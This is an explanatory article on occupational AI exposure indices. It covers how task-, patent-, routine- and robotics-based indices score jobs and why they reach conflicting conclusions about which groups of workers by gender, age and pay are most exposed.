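# Why occupational AI exposure indices disagree about which groups of workers are most affected

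## What an exposure index is and how it is turned into a claim about groups

An occupational AI exposure index scores each occupation by the extent to which artificial intelligence could do, or greatly speed up, its work. Equitable Growth, a Washington research centre, says in *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers …* that researchers build these indices because detailed data on how workers and firms use AI are still missing. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, list the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum among the organisations that rely on exposure measures to describe which workers AI may affect.

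Such descriptions concern incidence, the distribution of exposure across groups of workers such as women and men, age groups or pay levels. Researchers estimate incidence by combining the scores with data on who holds which job, and their answers conflict. Highly paid older men are the most exposed according to an index built from the wording of AI patents, women in clerical work according to indices built from judgments about single tasks, and low-paid workers according to indices of earlier automation.

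Exposure is a score for what a technology could do in an occupation. Use is what people actually ask AI systems to do. Augmentation is use that helps a worker do a task while the worker stays in charge of it. Displacement is a fall in employment, hiring or pay caused by a technology doing work that people used to do.

A high score does not imply displacement, since a firm may find AI too costly for the task, or may sell more at a lower price and keep its staff. Workers with low scores can also be displaced. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the ILO, the United Nations labour agency, gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their work when offices stopped needing typewriters, although nobody had automated the repairs. The brief advises governments against forecasting job losses from exposure scores. It also reports that researchers do not agree on what exposure means.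 Some treat it as a risk of automation, others as a potential for augmentation or for change of any kind. Two exposure indices may therefore be measuring different things.

### From tasks to an occupation's score

Most indices start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, abilities and working conditions of each occupation. Its classification contains 1,016 occupational titles, of which 923 have data (O\*NET, *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*). The current release of O\*NET's *Task Statements* has 18,838 entries, each tied to exactly one occupation. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) illustrates its index of automation in 124 countries with two of these tasks, calculating costs for billings or commissions and performing therapeutic wound care.

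The information about tasks comes largely from workers. Employees at randomly sampled businesses fill in standard questionnaires, and the programme covers about 200 occupations a year, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. O\*NET's *Task Ratings* gives the resulting figures for the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 911 occupations. A task is core if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0; all others are supplemental. O\*NET drops tasks of very low relevance from the list, and release 29.0 raised the limit from 10% to 25%.

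Some of these ratings are old. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports new task ratings for 205 occupations in the August 2026 release, but for only 78 to 100 in each of the five main releases before it. At that earlier pace, updating all 923 occupations would take more than nine releases, so an index probably scores some descriptions of work that predate the AI systems in question. The descriptions are also of American jobs, so researchers who apply them to other countries assume that people with the same job title do much the same tasks. The ILO warns that this assumption often fails, especially between rich and poor economies.

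The next step is to score each task. In a task-rating index, a rater (a person or a language model) judges whether AI could do the task or speed it up. Mouchel and colleagues score a task 1 if a general-purpose AI system could on its own cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality, and 0 if AI could not reach that threshold. Tasks that AI could speed up only with further software or vision tools receive an integration credit, a weight from 0 to 1 that Mouchel and colleagues set at 0.5 to match an earlier index.

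Other indices use different rules. Patent-based indices score a task by how closely its wording matches that of patents for a technology. Usage-based indices draw on records of what people ask AI systems to do. Ability-based indices score human abilities, such as inductive reasoning or arm-hand steadiness, instead of tasks, based on how closely each ability relates to what AI can do. These indices can use O\*NET's ratings of 52 abilities in 910 occupations.

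Averaging then produces the occupation's score. For an index built on tasks,

$$x_j=\sum_i w_{ij}\,t_{ij},\qquad \sum_i w_{ij}=1,$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the score of task $i$ in occupation $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of that task in the occupation. An ability-based index has the same form, with abilities in the place of tasks. Researchers commonly take the weights from O\*NET's importance ratings. Mouchel and colleagues prefer estimated shares of working time, which they derive from workers' answers about the relevance and frequency of each task.

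The choice of weights can change an occupation's score considerably. Suppose a clerk spends 60% of the day entering invoices (task score 1), 20% checking deliveries with a camera-based tool (0.5) and 20% receiving visitors (0). The occupation scores 0.70 if tasks are weighted by time and 0.50 if they are weighted equally. Both figures are averages of judgments about what AI could do, so neither is the share of the job that AI will take over.

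### From occupations to groups

A group's exposure is the average score of the jobs its members hold. For women and men,

$$E_W=\sum_j s_{Wj}\,x_j,\qquad E_M=\sum_j s_{Mj}\,x_j.$$

Here $s_{Wj}$ is the share of all employed women who work in occupation $j$, and $s_{Mj}$ is the same share for men. This differs from the percentage of an occupation's workers who are women. Nurses may be nine-tenths female and still account for only a few per cent of women's employment, and the formula uses the second figure. Averages for age groups or pay levels are calculated the same way.

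Most indices give everyone in an occupation the same score. A 24-year-old bookkeeper and a 60-year-old bookkeeper score the same, even if the younger one does most of the data entry and the older one mostly deals with clients. Differences by age or gender can then arise only because the groups hold different jobs. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) shows how much of a group difference occupation can account for. Among 5,784 workers in a 2023–24 survey, graduates rank 25.3 percentile points higher in exposure than people whose schooling ended at secondary level. Controlling for fairly broad occupational groups removes at least 86% of every statistically significant gap between groups of workers. The figure falls to 65% under the least favourable of the nine language models used as raters.

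Garg and colleagues reach a similar result for gender with a different method. Their index gives women and men in the same occupation and country the same score, but an occupation's score varies between countries. This lets them separate the effect of women and men holding different jobs from the effect of local conditions. Their index covers automation in general, and the figures here concern tasks in which a technology would only substitute for workers. Across 88 countries, women's average exposure of this kind is 1.77 percentage points higher than men's. Differences in the occupations women and men hold add 1.97 points to this gap, and country-specific scores reduce it by 0.20 points.

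The result also depends on whether exposure scores are assigned to occupations or industries. In high-income countries, Garg and colleagues find women 2.08 points more exposed than men when they compare occupations, but 2.59 points less exposed when they compare industries. *Inteligencia artificial y empleo en España* (2025) uses industries for its estimates of Spanish provinces, multiplying women's and men's employment in each sector by a single AI factor for that sector. This method gives a secretary and a site engineer at the same construction firm the same score, so it leaves out the division of office and manual work within firms.

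### How a change of index can reverse a gender gap

Subtracting men's average from women's gives the gender gap:

$$G=E_W-E_M=\sum_j (s_{Wj}-s_{Mj})\,x_j.$$

It is positive when women are more exposed. Now take two indices, P and L, and apply both to the same workforce. The employment shares stay fixed, so the difference between the two gaps is

$$G^L-G^P=\sum_j (s_{Wj}-s_{Mj})\,(x^L_j-x^P_j).$$

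An occupation contributes to the disagreement between two indices over the gender gap in exposure only if the indices score it differently and the share of women who work in it differs from the share of men who do. Its contribution is the product of these two differences.

An invented workforce of 100 women and 100 men in four occupations makes this concrete.

| Occupation | Women | Men | Score in P | Score in L | Part in the change of the gap |
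|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 30 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 | (0.30 − 0.10) × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.12 |
| Carers | 40 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | (0.40 − 0.10) × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.03 |
| Technicians | 10 | 50 | 0.7 | 0.2 | (0.10 − 0.50) × (0.2 − 0.7) = 0.20 |
| Engineers | 20 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.7 | (0.20 − 0.30) × (0.7 − 0.6) = −0.01 |

Men are more exposed than women by 0.25 under index P (0.57 versus 0.32), but women are more exposed than men by 0.09 under index L (0.51 versus 0.42). The gap changes by 0.34 between the indices even though the workers and their jobs are the same.

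Technicians account for more of the reversal than clerks do, 0.20 against 0.12. Half of the men work as technicians, and the score for that job is far lower in L than in P. The score for clerks is three times as high in L as in P, and women hold most of these jobs. A claim that women are the more exposed group may therefore result as much from a low score for men's work as from a high score for women's. Carers have the largest surplus of women of any occupation in the table but contribute only 0.03, because their scores are nearly the same in both indices. Engineers slightly reduce the reversal.

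These parts need care when two indices use different scales. Adding 0.1 to every score in L leaves the gap of 0.34 unchanged, because the differences in employment shares sum to zero. But it changes the parts: clerks now contribute 0.14, carers 0.06, technicians 0.16 and engineers −0.02. Stretching the scale changes the gap itself. Researchers therefore put indices on a common scale before comparing them, for example by making each run from 0 to 1, as the ILO brief does, though the indices can still measure different things after this rescaling.

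### Averages and shares above a cut-off

The same scores can also lead to quite different claims about groups. Under index L, the average scores are fairly close, at 0.51 for women and 0.42 for men. If a researcher instead reports the share of each group in jobs scored above 0.8, only clerks count, and the shares are 30% of women and 10% of men. With a cut-off of 0.5, engineers count too, and the shares become 50% of women and 40% of men.

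Studies can also express a gap as a percentage of overall exposure. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) does this for 138 countries, dividing the difference between women's and men's exposure by the national figure. In the invented workforce, the overall average under L is 0.465, so a gap of 0.09 is about 19% of that average.

Some published figures are based on counts of occupations, regardless of how many people work in each. According to an ILO text on the website eTrade for all, 16% of female-dominated occupations are in the highest exposure categories, compared with 3% of male-dominated ones. That comparison gives an occupation with ten thousand workers the same weight as one with a million. In the earlier example, the same method would give 50% for female-dominated occupations and zero for male-dominated ones, because index L puts one of the two female-dominated occupations above 0.8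 and neither of the male-dominated ones.

Published results on gender show a similar spread. The OECD finds that women and men have roughly the same exposure on average across 22 countries. However, *AI and jobs*, a literature review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that 8.5% of women's jobs and 3.9% of men's in high-income countries fall into the high-exposure group. The two results use different indices as well as different statistics (an average and a share above a cut-off), so the cut-off explains at most part of the contrast.

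Switching from one index to another can lower a group's average exposure while raising the share of its workers in occupations that score above a cutoff. Mouchel and colleagues compare a 2023 index, for which the language model GPT-4 rated the tasks, with their own version, which they fitted to records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. For the best-paid fifth of US workers, average exposure falls from 0.498 in the older index to 0.418 in the newer one, but the share in occupations scored above 0.5 rises from 34.2% to 38.4%.

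Two occupations from the same comparison help explain how this can happen. General pediatricians fall from 0.48 to 0.05, which lowers an average but doesn't change the count, because they were already below the cut-off. Market research analysts rise from 0.50, right at the cut-off, to 0.89.

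## Indices of earlier automation: routine work, computerisation and robots

Economists ranked occupations by how easily machines could take over their work long before large language models appeared. Their indices cover office software, industrial machinery and robots, and the workers with the highest scores mostly earn middle or low wages. AI indices tend to give higher scores to high-wage jobs, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that measures from several studies converge on this pattern. The difference comes partly from the technologies and partly from how researchers built each index.

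### Routine work and middle-wage jobs

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) divided tasks into cognitive and manual, and each of these into routine and non-routine. A task is routine if it follows rules explicit enough for a programmer to write down. Examples are copying figures into a ledger and repeating one step on an assembly line. In their model, computers replace people in routine tasks, both cognitive and manual, and raise the productivity of people who do non-routine cognitive work such as management or design. The model predicts no large effect on non-routine manual work such as cleaning a house.

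Later researchers turned this scheme into a single number, routine task intensity. Brussevich, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2018), in *Gender, Technology, and the Future of Work*, a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), calculate it for each worker $i$ as

$$RTI_i=\text{Routine}_i-\text{Abstract}_i-\text{Manual}_i,$$

where "abstract" covers analytical and interpersonal tasks and "manual" covers only non-routine physical work. The result runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means more routine work.

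The two subtractions explain why middle-wage jobs score highest. In an invented example that leaves out the final rescaling, a payroll clerk with 0.8 for routine, 0.3 for abstract and 0.1 for manual work scores 0.4. A manager (0.2, 0.9 and 0.1) scores −0.8 because the index subtracts abstract work. A care assistant (0.4, 0.2 and 0.8) scores −0.6 because it also subtracts manual work. High-paid and low-paid jobs therefore both score low, while clerical and factory jobs, which often pay wages in between, score high.

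Employment data from the period fit this picture. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) cites evidence that American workers moved from middle-income manufacturing into low-income service jobs while high-income cognitive work also grew. According to research cited by Brussevich and colleagues, this kind of technology reduced employment mainly in middle-skill occupations in 16 western European countries.

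The measure depends on someone deciding which tasks are routine. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, report the criticism that this is circular, since researchers may label a task routine because they already expect machines to do it. The set of tasks that count as routine also changes over time. In 2004 Levy and Murnane doubted that anyone could find the rules behind a driver's left turn against oncoming traffic, but in 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

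### Frey and Osborne's probabilities of computerisation

Frey and Osborne concluded from cases like this that machines were no longer limited to routine tasks. They argued that, with enough data, machine learning and mobile robots could take over almost any task that did not run into one of three engineering bottlenecks: perceiving and handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

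They began by labelling the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each occupation's O\*NET tasks and job description and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could perform the tasks, given large amounts of data. They gave an occupation a 1 if they judged all of its tasks automatable and a 0 otherwise.

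Next they chose nine O\*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stand for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of fine arts stand for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others stand for social intelligence. For most of these, O\*NET records the level of ability a job requires. On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level and performing open-heart surgery requires a high level.

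A statistical classifier then learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the labels varied with the nine variables. The type they used, a Gaussian process classifier, does not assume a straight-line relationship, so one variable can matter more when another is high. For each occupation it estimates a value $f$, which a logistic function converts into a probability of computerisation:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}.$$

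A value of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a value of 2 gives 0.88. Frey and Osborne calculated this probability for 702 occupations. They included the 70 they had already labelled so that the classifier could correct labels that did not fit the general pattern.

To test the method, they trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and compared its predictions with the labels of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This is good evidence that the labels follow the nine variables consistently, but not that the experts were right about the technology, because the test compares their judgments only with one another.

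Frey and Osborne put 47% of US employment in occupations with a probability of computerisation above 0.7, 19% between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% below 0.3. The high-risk group included most workers in transport and logistics, office support and production, and a substantial share of those in sales, services and construction. Most managers, teachers, health professionals, engineers and scientists were at low risk. Lawyers were also in the low-risk group, but paralegals were in the high-risk group. The 47% is an estimate of the share of jobs that machines could take over, "perhaps" within a decade or two, not a forecast of displacement. The calculation leaves out wages, the price of equipment and regulation.

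Risk fell strongly with both pay and education. Among the nine variables, originality averaged 51 in low-risk occupations and 32 in high-risk ones, and persuasion averaged 48 and 32. Manual dexterity was higher in high-risk occupations, averaging 36 compared with 22 in low-risk ones. In this index, creative and social demands therefore protected a job far more than manual dexterity did. Jobs with such demands tend to require degrees and pay well, which helps explain why risk fell with pay and education. Many low-wage service jobs now counted as high-risk, although they score low on routine task intensity.

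The pay pattern thus depends on a 2013 judgment that creative and social work would resist automation for decades. There is no reason to lower a job's score for requiring originality or persuasion when an index measures exposure to a technology that can write and reason. If those skills don't lower the score, many professional jobs no longer score low.

### Workers' own reports of their tasks

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of computerisation. Arntz and colleagues objected that people with the same job title often do quite different tasks, and that machines usually take over single tasks rather than whole occupations. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks people aged 16 to 65 in many countries what they do at work and how often.

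The survey data gave only broad occupation codes, so each American respondent could match several of Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Arntz and colleagues attached all the matching values to the respondent and fitted the model

$$y_{ij}=\sum_n \beta_n x_{in}+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

in which $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th candidate probability for person $i$, the $x_{in}$ are the person's tasks and other characteristics, including education, income and gender, and the $\beta_n$ measure how strongly each one is related to automation risk. They then gave more weight to the candidate values closest to the model's prediction, fitted the model again and repeated the process until the weights settled. (They used a version of the model that keeps predictions between 0% and 100%.) Finally, they applied the American estimates to workers in 20 other OECD countries.

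Only 9% of US workers had at least a 70% risk of automation, compared with Frey and Osborne's estimate of 47%. The average across the 21 countries was also 9%, and national figures ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

Working with other people lowers a person's predicted risk, which helps explain how the share could fall so far. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% probability of automation, so all of them counted as high-risk. Yet in a US survey that Arntz and colleagues cite, only 24% of these clerks could do their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, whose probability of automation was 92%, only 4% could. An individual clerk or salesperson who works with others can therefore fall below the cut-off.

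Accounting for variation within occupations can raise or lower the share of workers at high risk. If every worker in an occupation scores 0.65, spreading their scores out will push some of them above the 0.7 threshold. The share fell in Arntz and colleagues' study because Frey and Osborne's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, and using individual data moved workers away from both ends. When Arntz and colleagues assigned the occupation-level probabilities to the same American respondents, the two clusters reappeared, so the change did not come from using a different sample. Some of it may still be a statistical effect, since a regression's predictions usually vary less than the values used to fit it.

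The two studies disagree about how many workers are at high risk (47% versus 9%), but agree about which workers those are. Arntz and colleagues also found the highest risk among people with little education and low income, in every country they examined. This only weakly confirms Frey and Osborne's result, because Arntz and colleagues fitted their model to Frey and Osborne's probabilities and used education and income among the predictors.

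The country results also matter for studies that apply American job descriptions abroad. Differences in the mix of industries and occupations explained little of the gap between most countries and the United States; instead, people in the same occupation did different tasks in different countries. Countries where workers spend more time communicating, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, tended to have smaller high-risk shares than countries such as Germany and Italy.

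A second OECD study, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training*, used finer occupation codes and stayed closer to the original bottlenecks. It relied on the Canadian part of the survey, which has four-digit codes, as Quintini's 2019 conference slides, also titled *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, explain. These codes made it possible to match the experts' labels to individual workers more precisely. Across 32 countries, the study rated about 14% of jobs as highly automatable. The way people do another 32% could change substantially, according to *Putting faces to the jobs at risk of automation* (2018), a summary of the OECD's findings by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

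These estimates also showed an age pattern, which Frey and Osborne had not reported. Risk was highest in jobs held by teenagers, lowest at ages 30 to 35, and then rose gradually. Part of this U-shape comes from the jobs themselves, since Lewis Silkin reports a higher risk in student and entry-level jobs than in the jobs of older workers. Because the scores vary within occupations, the U-shape can also reflect differences between younger and older workers in the same job. Nedelkoska and Quintini concluded that automation might matter more for policy on youth unemployment than on early retirement.

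The OECD has since described high-risk jobs more cautiously. Its *Changing skill needs in the labour market* estimates that even in the highest-risk occupations, only 18 to 27% of required skills and abilities are highly automatable. The OECD expects these jobs to change and their workers to need retraining, but it does not expect the jobs to disappear completely.

### Small and unstable gender gaps

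In their IMF study, Brussevich and colleagues found that women were somewhat more at risk than men. Across 30 countries in the Survey of Adult Skills, women's routine task intensity was 13% higher on average. Women reported more repetitive work, less flexibility and less learning on the job. They also reported fewer analytical tasks and less physical labour, which raises their score because the formula subtracts both kinds of work. Part of the gap therefore arises because men do more heavy work, which protects workers from office software but not necessarily from robots.

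In a separate estimate, the study predicted each worker's probability of automation from tasks and personal characteristics. This probability exceeded 70% for 11% of women and 9% of men. Of the 54 million workers above this cut-off, 26 million were women and about 28 million were men, so men made up slightly more than half of the high-risk group despite their lower rate. Among women, those aged 40 and over, those with less education, and those in clerical, service and sales jobs had a disproportionate share of the risk.

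The gender gap is modest partly because earlier automation affects some jobs typically held by women and others typically held by men. Frey and Osborne's high-risk group contains office clerks and cashiers, many of them women, but also drivers and machine operators, most of them men. These occupations have opposite signs in the gender-gap formula and largely cancel out. There is a similar offset in the OECD's individual-level estimates, which allow tasks to vary within occupations. Women more often work in occupations with a low automation risk, but they do more automatable tasks.

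Because these forces are so evenly balanced, the result depends on the country and the index. Women's routine task intensity is 36% higher in Lithuania than in Norway. The gap between women and men is generally smaller where more women are in the labour force, although Turkey has both the lowest female participation and the smallest gap. Later work cited by the OECD reversed the overall result and found that men were more likely to hold jobs at higher risk from automation of all kinds. Typical examples are metal workers, drivers and builders without a degree, whose exposure to AI is low.

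### A robotics index that runs opposite to an AI index

Frey and Osborne scored software and robots together, so clerks and lorry drivers fell into the same risk group. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) scores robots alone. Its index covers capabilities that researchers hope robots will gain, as well as what robots do today.

Sartor and colleagues used a language model to extract 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects or moving over terrain, from 78 academic, industry and standards documents. A second model rated how closely each capability relates to each of O\*NET's 52 abilities, on a scale from 0 to 4. It gave 20 ratings per pair, five from each of four professional viewpoints, including a robotics engineer's and an occupational therapist's. Sartor and colleagues averaged each pair's ratings, divided the average by 4 and added the results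 across capabilities to get a relatedness score for each ability. Spatial orientation has the highest score, 11.75, and written expression the lowest, 0.31. An occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, with each ability weighted by its importance in that occupation multiplied by the level required. They then standardised exposure so that 0 is the average occupation and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

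Sartor and colleagues compared this index with an ability-based index of exposure to language models, using 682 occupations in 22 job families. The two indices rank the families in almost exactly opposite order, with a rank correlation of −0.93 (−1 is a perfect reversal). The table shows some of their scores beside Frey and Osborne's risk groups.

| Job family | Risk of computerisation, 2013 | Robotics exposure, 2026 | Exposure to language models |
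|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | Substantial share high | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and material moving | Mostly high | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | Mostly high | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Office and administrative support | Mostly high | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Management | Mostly low | −0.92 | 1.01 |
| Business and finance | Mostly low | −1.03 | 1.19 |
| Education and library work | Mostly low | −1.45 | 1.02 |

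Office work scores high in both the 2013 index and the language-model index. Drivers, builders and production workers score above average in the 2013 index but below average in the language-model index, while the reverse is true of managers, finance professionals and teachers.

Much of the reversal between robotics and AI probably reflects O\*NET's division between physical and cognitive work. Sartor and colleagues built a crude version of their index that gives 1 to each of the 19 physical and psychomotor abilities and 0 to the rest. It ranks occupations almost as the full index does, with a correlation of 0.93. The averaging adds to the contrast because each ability's weight is a share of the occupation's total, so a job with more weight on written expression has less left for manual dexterity.

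The demographic results resemble Frey and Osborne's for pay and education but show a much clearer gender pattern. Average robotics exposure falls from 0.23 in the lowest-paid group of occupations to −0.65 in the highest-paid. It falls more steeply with education, from 0.85 in the occupations that require the least to −1.22 in those that require the most. It averages 1.11 in the occupations with the smallest share of women and −0.48 in those with the largest. Exposure declines slightly as the share of Asian workers rises and shows no clear trend with the share of white or Black workers. Sartor and colleagues give no results by age.

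These figures compare groups of occupations, not groups of workers, so they do not give the average exposure of women and men. In a separate calculation by industry, which does account for employment, 18% of US workers are in industries with high robotics exposure and 43% are in industries with high AI exposure.

The ranking of occupations in Sartor and colleagues' index is fairly robust. It correlates at 0.79 with a score that Webb derived from robot patents and at 0.77 with an index from Anthropic, for which a language model judged whether robots demonstrated today can do each physical task. The disagreements are mostly about how far ahead to look. Dentists and optometrists score high in Sartor and colleagues' index because their work requires abilities closely related to robot capabilities, but they score almost zero in Anthropic's because no robot has yet been shown to do that work.

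## A patent-based index that points to older, well-paid men

The robot scores that Sartor and colleagues compared with their own come from Michael Webb's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019). Webb scored occupations separately for exposure to robots, software and AI. He used the same procedure and O\*NET tasks each time and changed only the patents, so his three rankings are easier to compare with one another than indices by different researchers. In the AI ranking, exposure is highest in well-paid jobs, among older workers and in mostly male occupations.

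### From patent titles to occupation scores

Webb counts a patent as an AI patent if it contains the term "neural network", "deep learning", "supervised learning" or "reinforcement learning". Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019) put the number of these patents at 16,400 in *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?*, which applied his scores to the US workforce for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

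A program then picks out the verbs and their objects from the patents' titles. "Method for diagnosing diseases", for example, gives the pair "diagnose disease". The AI patents yielded about 8,000 pairs. The most common verbs include "recognize", "predict", "detect" and "control", with objects such as faces, speech, fraud, traffic and turbines.

The program splits O\*NET's tasks in the same way. A doctor's task of interpreting tests to diagnose a patient's condition contains the pairs "interpret test" and "diagnose condition". Webb groups related nouns under broader concepts, so "diagnose condition" matches "diagnose disease". Each pair in a task then receives a value $f_c$, the share of all pairs in AI patent titles that match it. The score of occupation $j$ is a weighted average of these values:

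$$x_j=\frac{\sum_k w_{kj}\sum_{c\in S_k} f_c}{\sum_k w_{kj}\,n_k}.$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of pairs in task $k$, $n_k$ is the number of those pairs, and $w_{kj}$ is the task's weight, which reflects its frequency, importance and relevance in the job.

Suppose a doctor's only tasks were the one above, with a weight of 0.6, and "prescribe medicine", with a weight of 0.4. If "diagnose condition" matched 0.4% of the pairs in AI patents and the other two pairs matched none, the score would be (0.6 × 0.4%) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.15%. The scores are useful only for comparing occupations, so Muro and colleagues express them as standard deviations above or below the average. Of the 769 occupations in the data, 740 match at least one AI patent.

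### Who is exposed to robots, software and AI

In a draft of May 2019, Webb reported that low-wage jobs are the most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI. AI exposure peaks near the 90th percentile of wages and is lower at the very top, for example among chief executives. Men under 30 are the most exposed group to robots. Older workers are more exposed to AI because many of the exposed jobs require long training or experience.

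Men are more exposed than women in all three rankings. This is surprising for software, because women's jobs have higher routine task intensity. Part of the gap may come from using patents to measure exposure. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, matched patents to the tasks of US occupations from 1850 onwards and found that jobs built on dealing with people had low exposure in every period. Inventors mostly patent ways of handling things and data, while women more often work with people, in teaching and care.

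The top of Webb's AI ranking includes clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists and power plant operators. People in these jobs look for patterns in measurements, interpret them or keep a process within limits, and AI patents of the time described much the same activities. Cooks and fast-food workers are near the bottom, 1.37 and 1.01 standard deviations below average.

Scores for whole job families show more clearly why men have higher exposure on this index. The table gives a selection from Muro and colleagues, and its last column compares women's share of each family with their 47.9% share of all jobs.

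| Job family | AI exposure | Women's share compared with all jobs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.48 | −22.8 |
| Computing and mathematics | 1.04 | −22.3 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.86 | −32.1 |
| Production | 0.84 | −19.4 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.39 | −44.8 |
| Transport and material moving | 0.38 | −30.0 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.26 | +27.9 |
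| Management | 0.25 | −6.2 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.34 | +22.8 |
| Education | −0.37 | +25.4 |
| Healthcare support | −0.45 | +38.6 |
| Personal care | −0.62 | +27.7 |

Men and well-paid workers both have high exposure on this index, but they are partly different people. Engineers and programmers fit both descriptions, but farm workers, machine operators, builders and drivers also score above average, and construction and transport score higher than management. Typical phrases in AI patents, such as "control engine" and "detect defect", match work done in factories and vehicles as well as in laboratories.

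Office work matters just as much for the gender gap. Women hold about 71% of office jobs, which score below average in Webb's index. In the language-model index that Sartor and colleagues used, office work is above average, while construction and transport are well below it. All three differences raise women's exposure relative to men's. Brookings researchers later used task ratings instead of patents and drew attention to women in office work.

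### The historical check and the wage projection

Robots and software had decades to spread, so Webb could test whether his exposure scores for them were associated with lower employment. He compared occupations within the same industries between 1980 and 2010. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with a fall in an occupation's share of employment of 9 to 18% for robots and 7 to 11% for software. Wages also declined.

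Webb does not call these relationships causal, because other changes, such as offshoring, may have affected the same occupations. The results also describe occupations, not the people in them. Webb notes that an occupation can shrink by hiring fewer young people. Studies such as *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) link patents to data on individual workers to see what happens to them.

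A later test supports the software result better than the robot result. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, repeated the exercise with their own method for matching patents to tasks. For software, the same move up the exposure ranking was associated with a fall of 3 to 10% in employment share, depending on the control variables. For robots, the change ranged from an 18% rise when they did not control for education to a 9% fall when they controlled for both education and initial wages.

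Webb then used the estimates for robots and software to project the effect of AI on wages. If $\beta$ is the change in the logarithm of wages that goes with one more unit of exposure, the projected change in the ratio of high to low wages is

$$\Delta\log\frac{w_{90}}{w_{10}}=\beta\,(x_{90}-x_{10}),$$

where 90 and 10 stand for jobs at the 90th and 10th wage percentiles. For earlier technologies $\beta$ was negative, and exposure to AI is higher at the 90th percentile than at the 10th, so the ratio falls. To take invented figures, suppose 50 percentile points of extra exposure lower wages by 6%, and the better-paid jobs rank 40 points higher in exposure. The ratio would then fall by about 5%. Webb concludes that AI will reduce inequality between the 90th and 10th percentiles but leave the top 1% unaffected.

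This projection assumes that AI will replace labour in the long run, as robots and software did. The longer historical record only partly supports this assumption. Liu and colleagues found that patents related to manual tasks consistently preceded falls in employment, but patents related to cognitive tasks were associated with employment gains before information technology spread and with losses only after the 1960s. Someone applying Webb's assumption to cognitive work in 1950 would therefore have predicted losses instead of gains.

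The spread of exposure across a job's tasks matters too. At the same average exposure, Liu and colleagues found better employment growth in occupations where it was concentrated in a few tasks, since workers could shift their time to the others. Radiology may be one such occupation. Muro and colleagues cite an estimate that image recognition affects only two of the 29 tasks O\*NET lists for radiologists. Webb's average does not distinguish a job with a few heavily exposed tasks from one whose tasks are all slightly exposed.

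### The Brookings report of November 2019

Muro and colleagues combined Webb's AI scores with census data for 2017 to compare exposure across groups of workers. Men had an average exposure of 0.22 and women −0.06. Asian American workers averaged 0.19, white workers 0.10, Hispanic workers 0.04 and Black workers 0.02. They identified men, "prime-age" workers, and white and Asian American workers as those most likely to feel the effects of AI.

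Prime-age workers, those aged 25 to 54, averaged 0.13, compared with 0.10 for people aged 55 to 64, −0.03 for those aged 65 and over, and −0.10 for those under 25. Exposed workers are therefore "older" mainly in comparison with the youngest group. An earlier Brookings analysis of automation had found the highest risk among people aged 16 to 24, many of whom prepare food, but the same jobs gave young workers the lowest AI exposure in the patent-based index.

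The gender gap of 0.28 standard deviations is small compared with the gaps between occupations, such as computer programmers at 1.96 and fast-food workers at −1.01. The small figure for Hispanic workers averages over large differences between occupations. They are heavily overrepresented in farming, the most exposed occupational family, but also in cleaning and food preparation, which score far below average.

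Brookings' *What jobs are affected by AI?*, the online summary of the report, made the differences by education look much larger than they are. It describes people with bachelor's degrees as more than five times as exposed as people with only a high-school education, based on dividing their scores, 0.21 and 0.04. But zero on this scale means average exposure rather than none, so such ratios are meaningless. Dividing men's score by women's, for example, gives minus 3.7. Adding 1 to every score would leave the differences between groups unchanged but reduce the education ratio from more than five to 1.16.

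Muro and colleagues were more careful about their cut-offs, which they called "quite arbitrary". They classed 18% of jobs as high-exposure, 34% as medium and 48% as low. To set the cut-offs, they found the percentiles of occupations at which scores on a McKinsey automation index reached 30% and 70%, then used Webb's scores at the same percentiles. The size of the high-exposure group therefore depends partly on an older index that covered other technologies.

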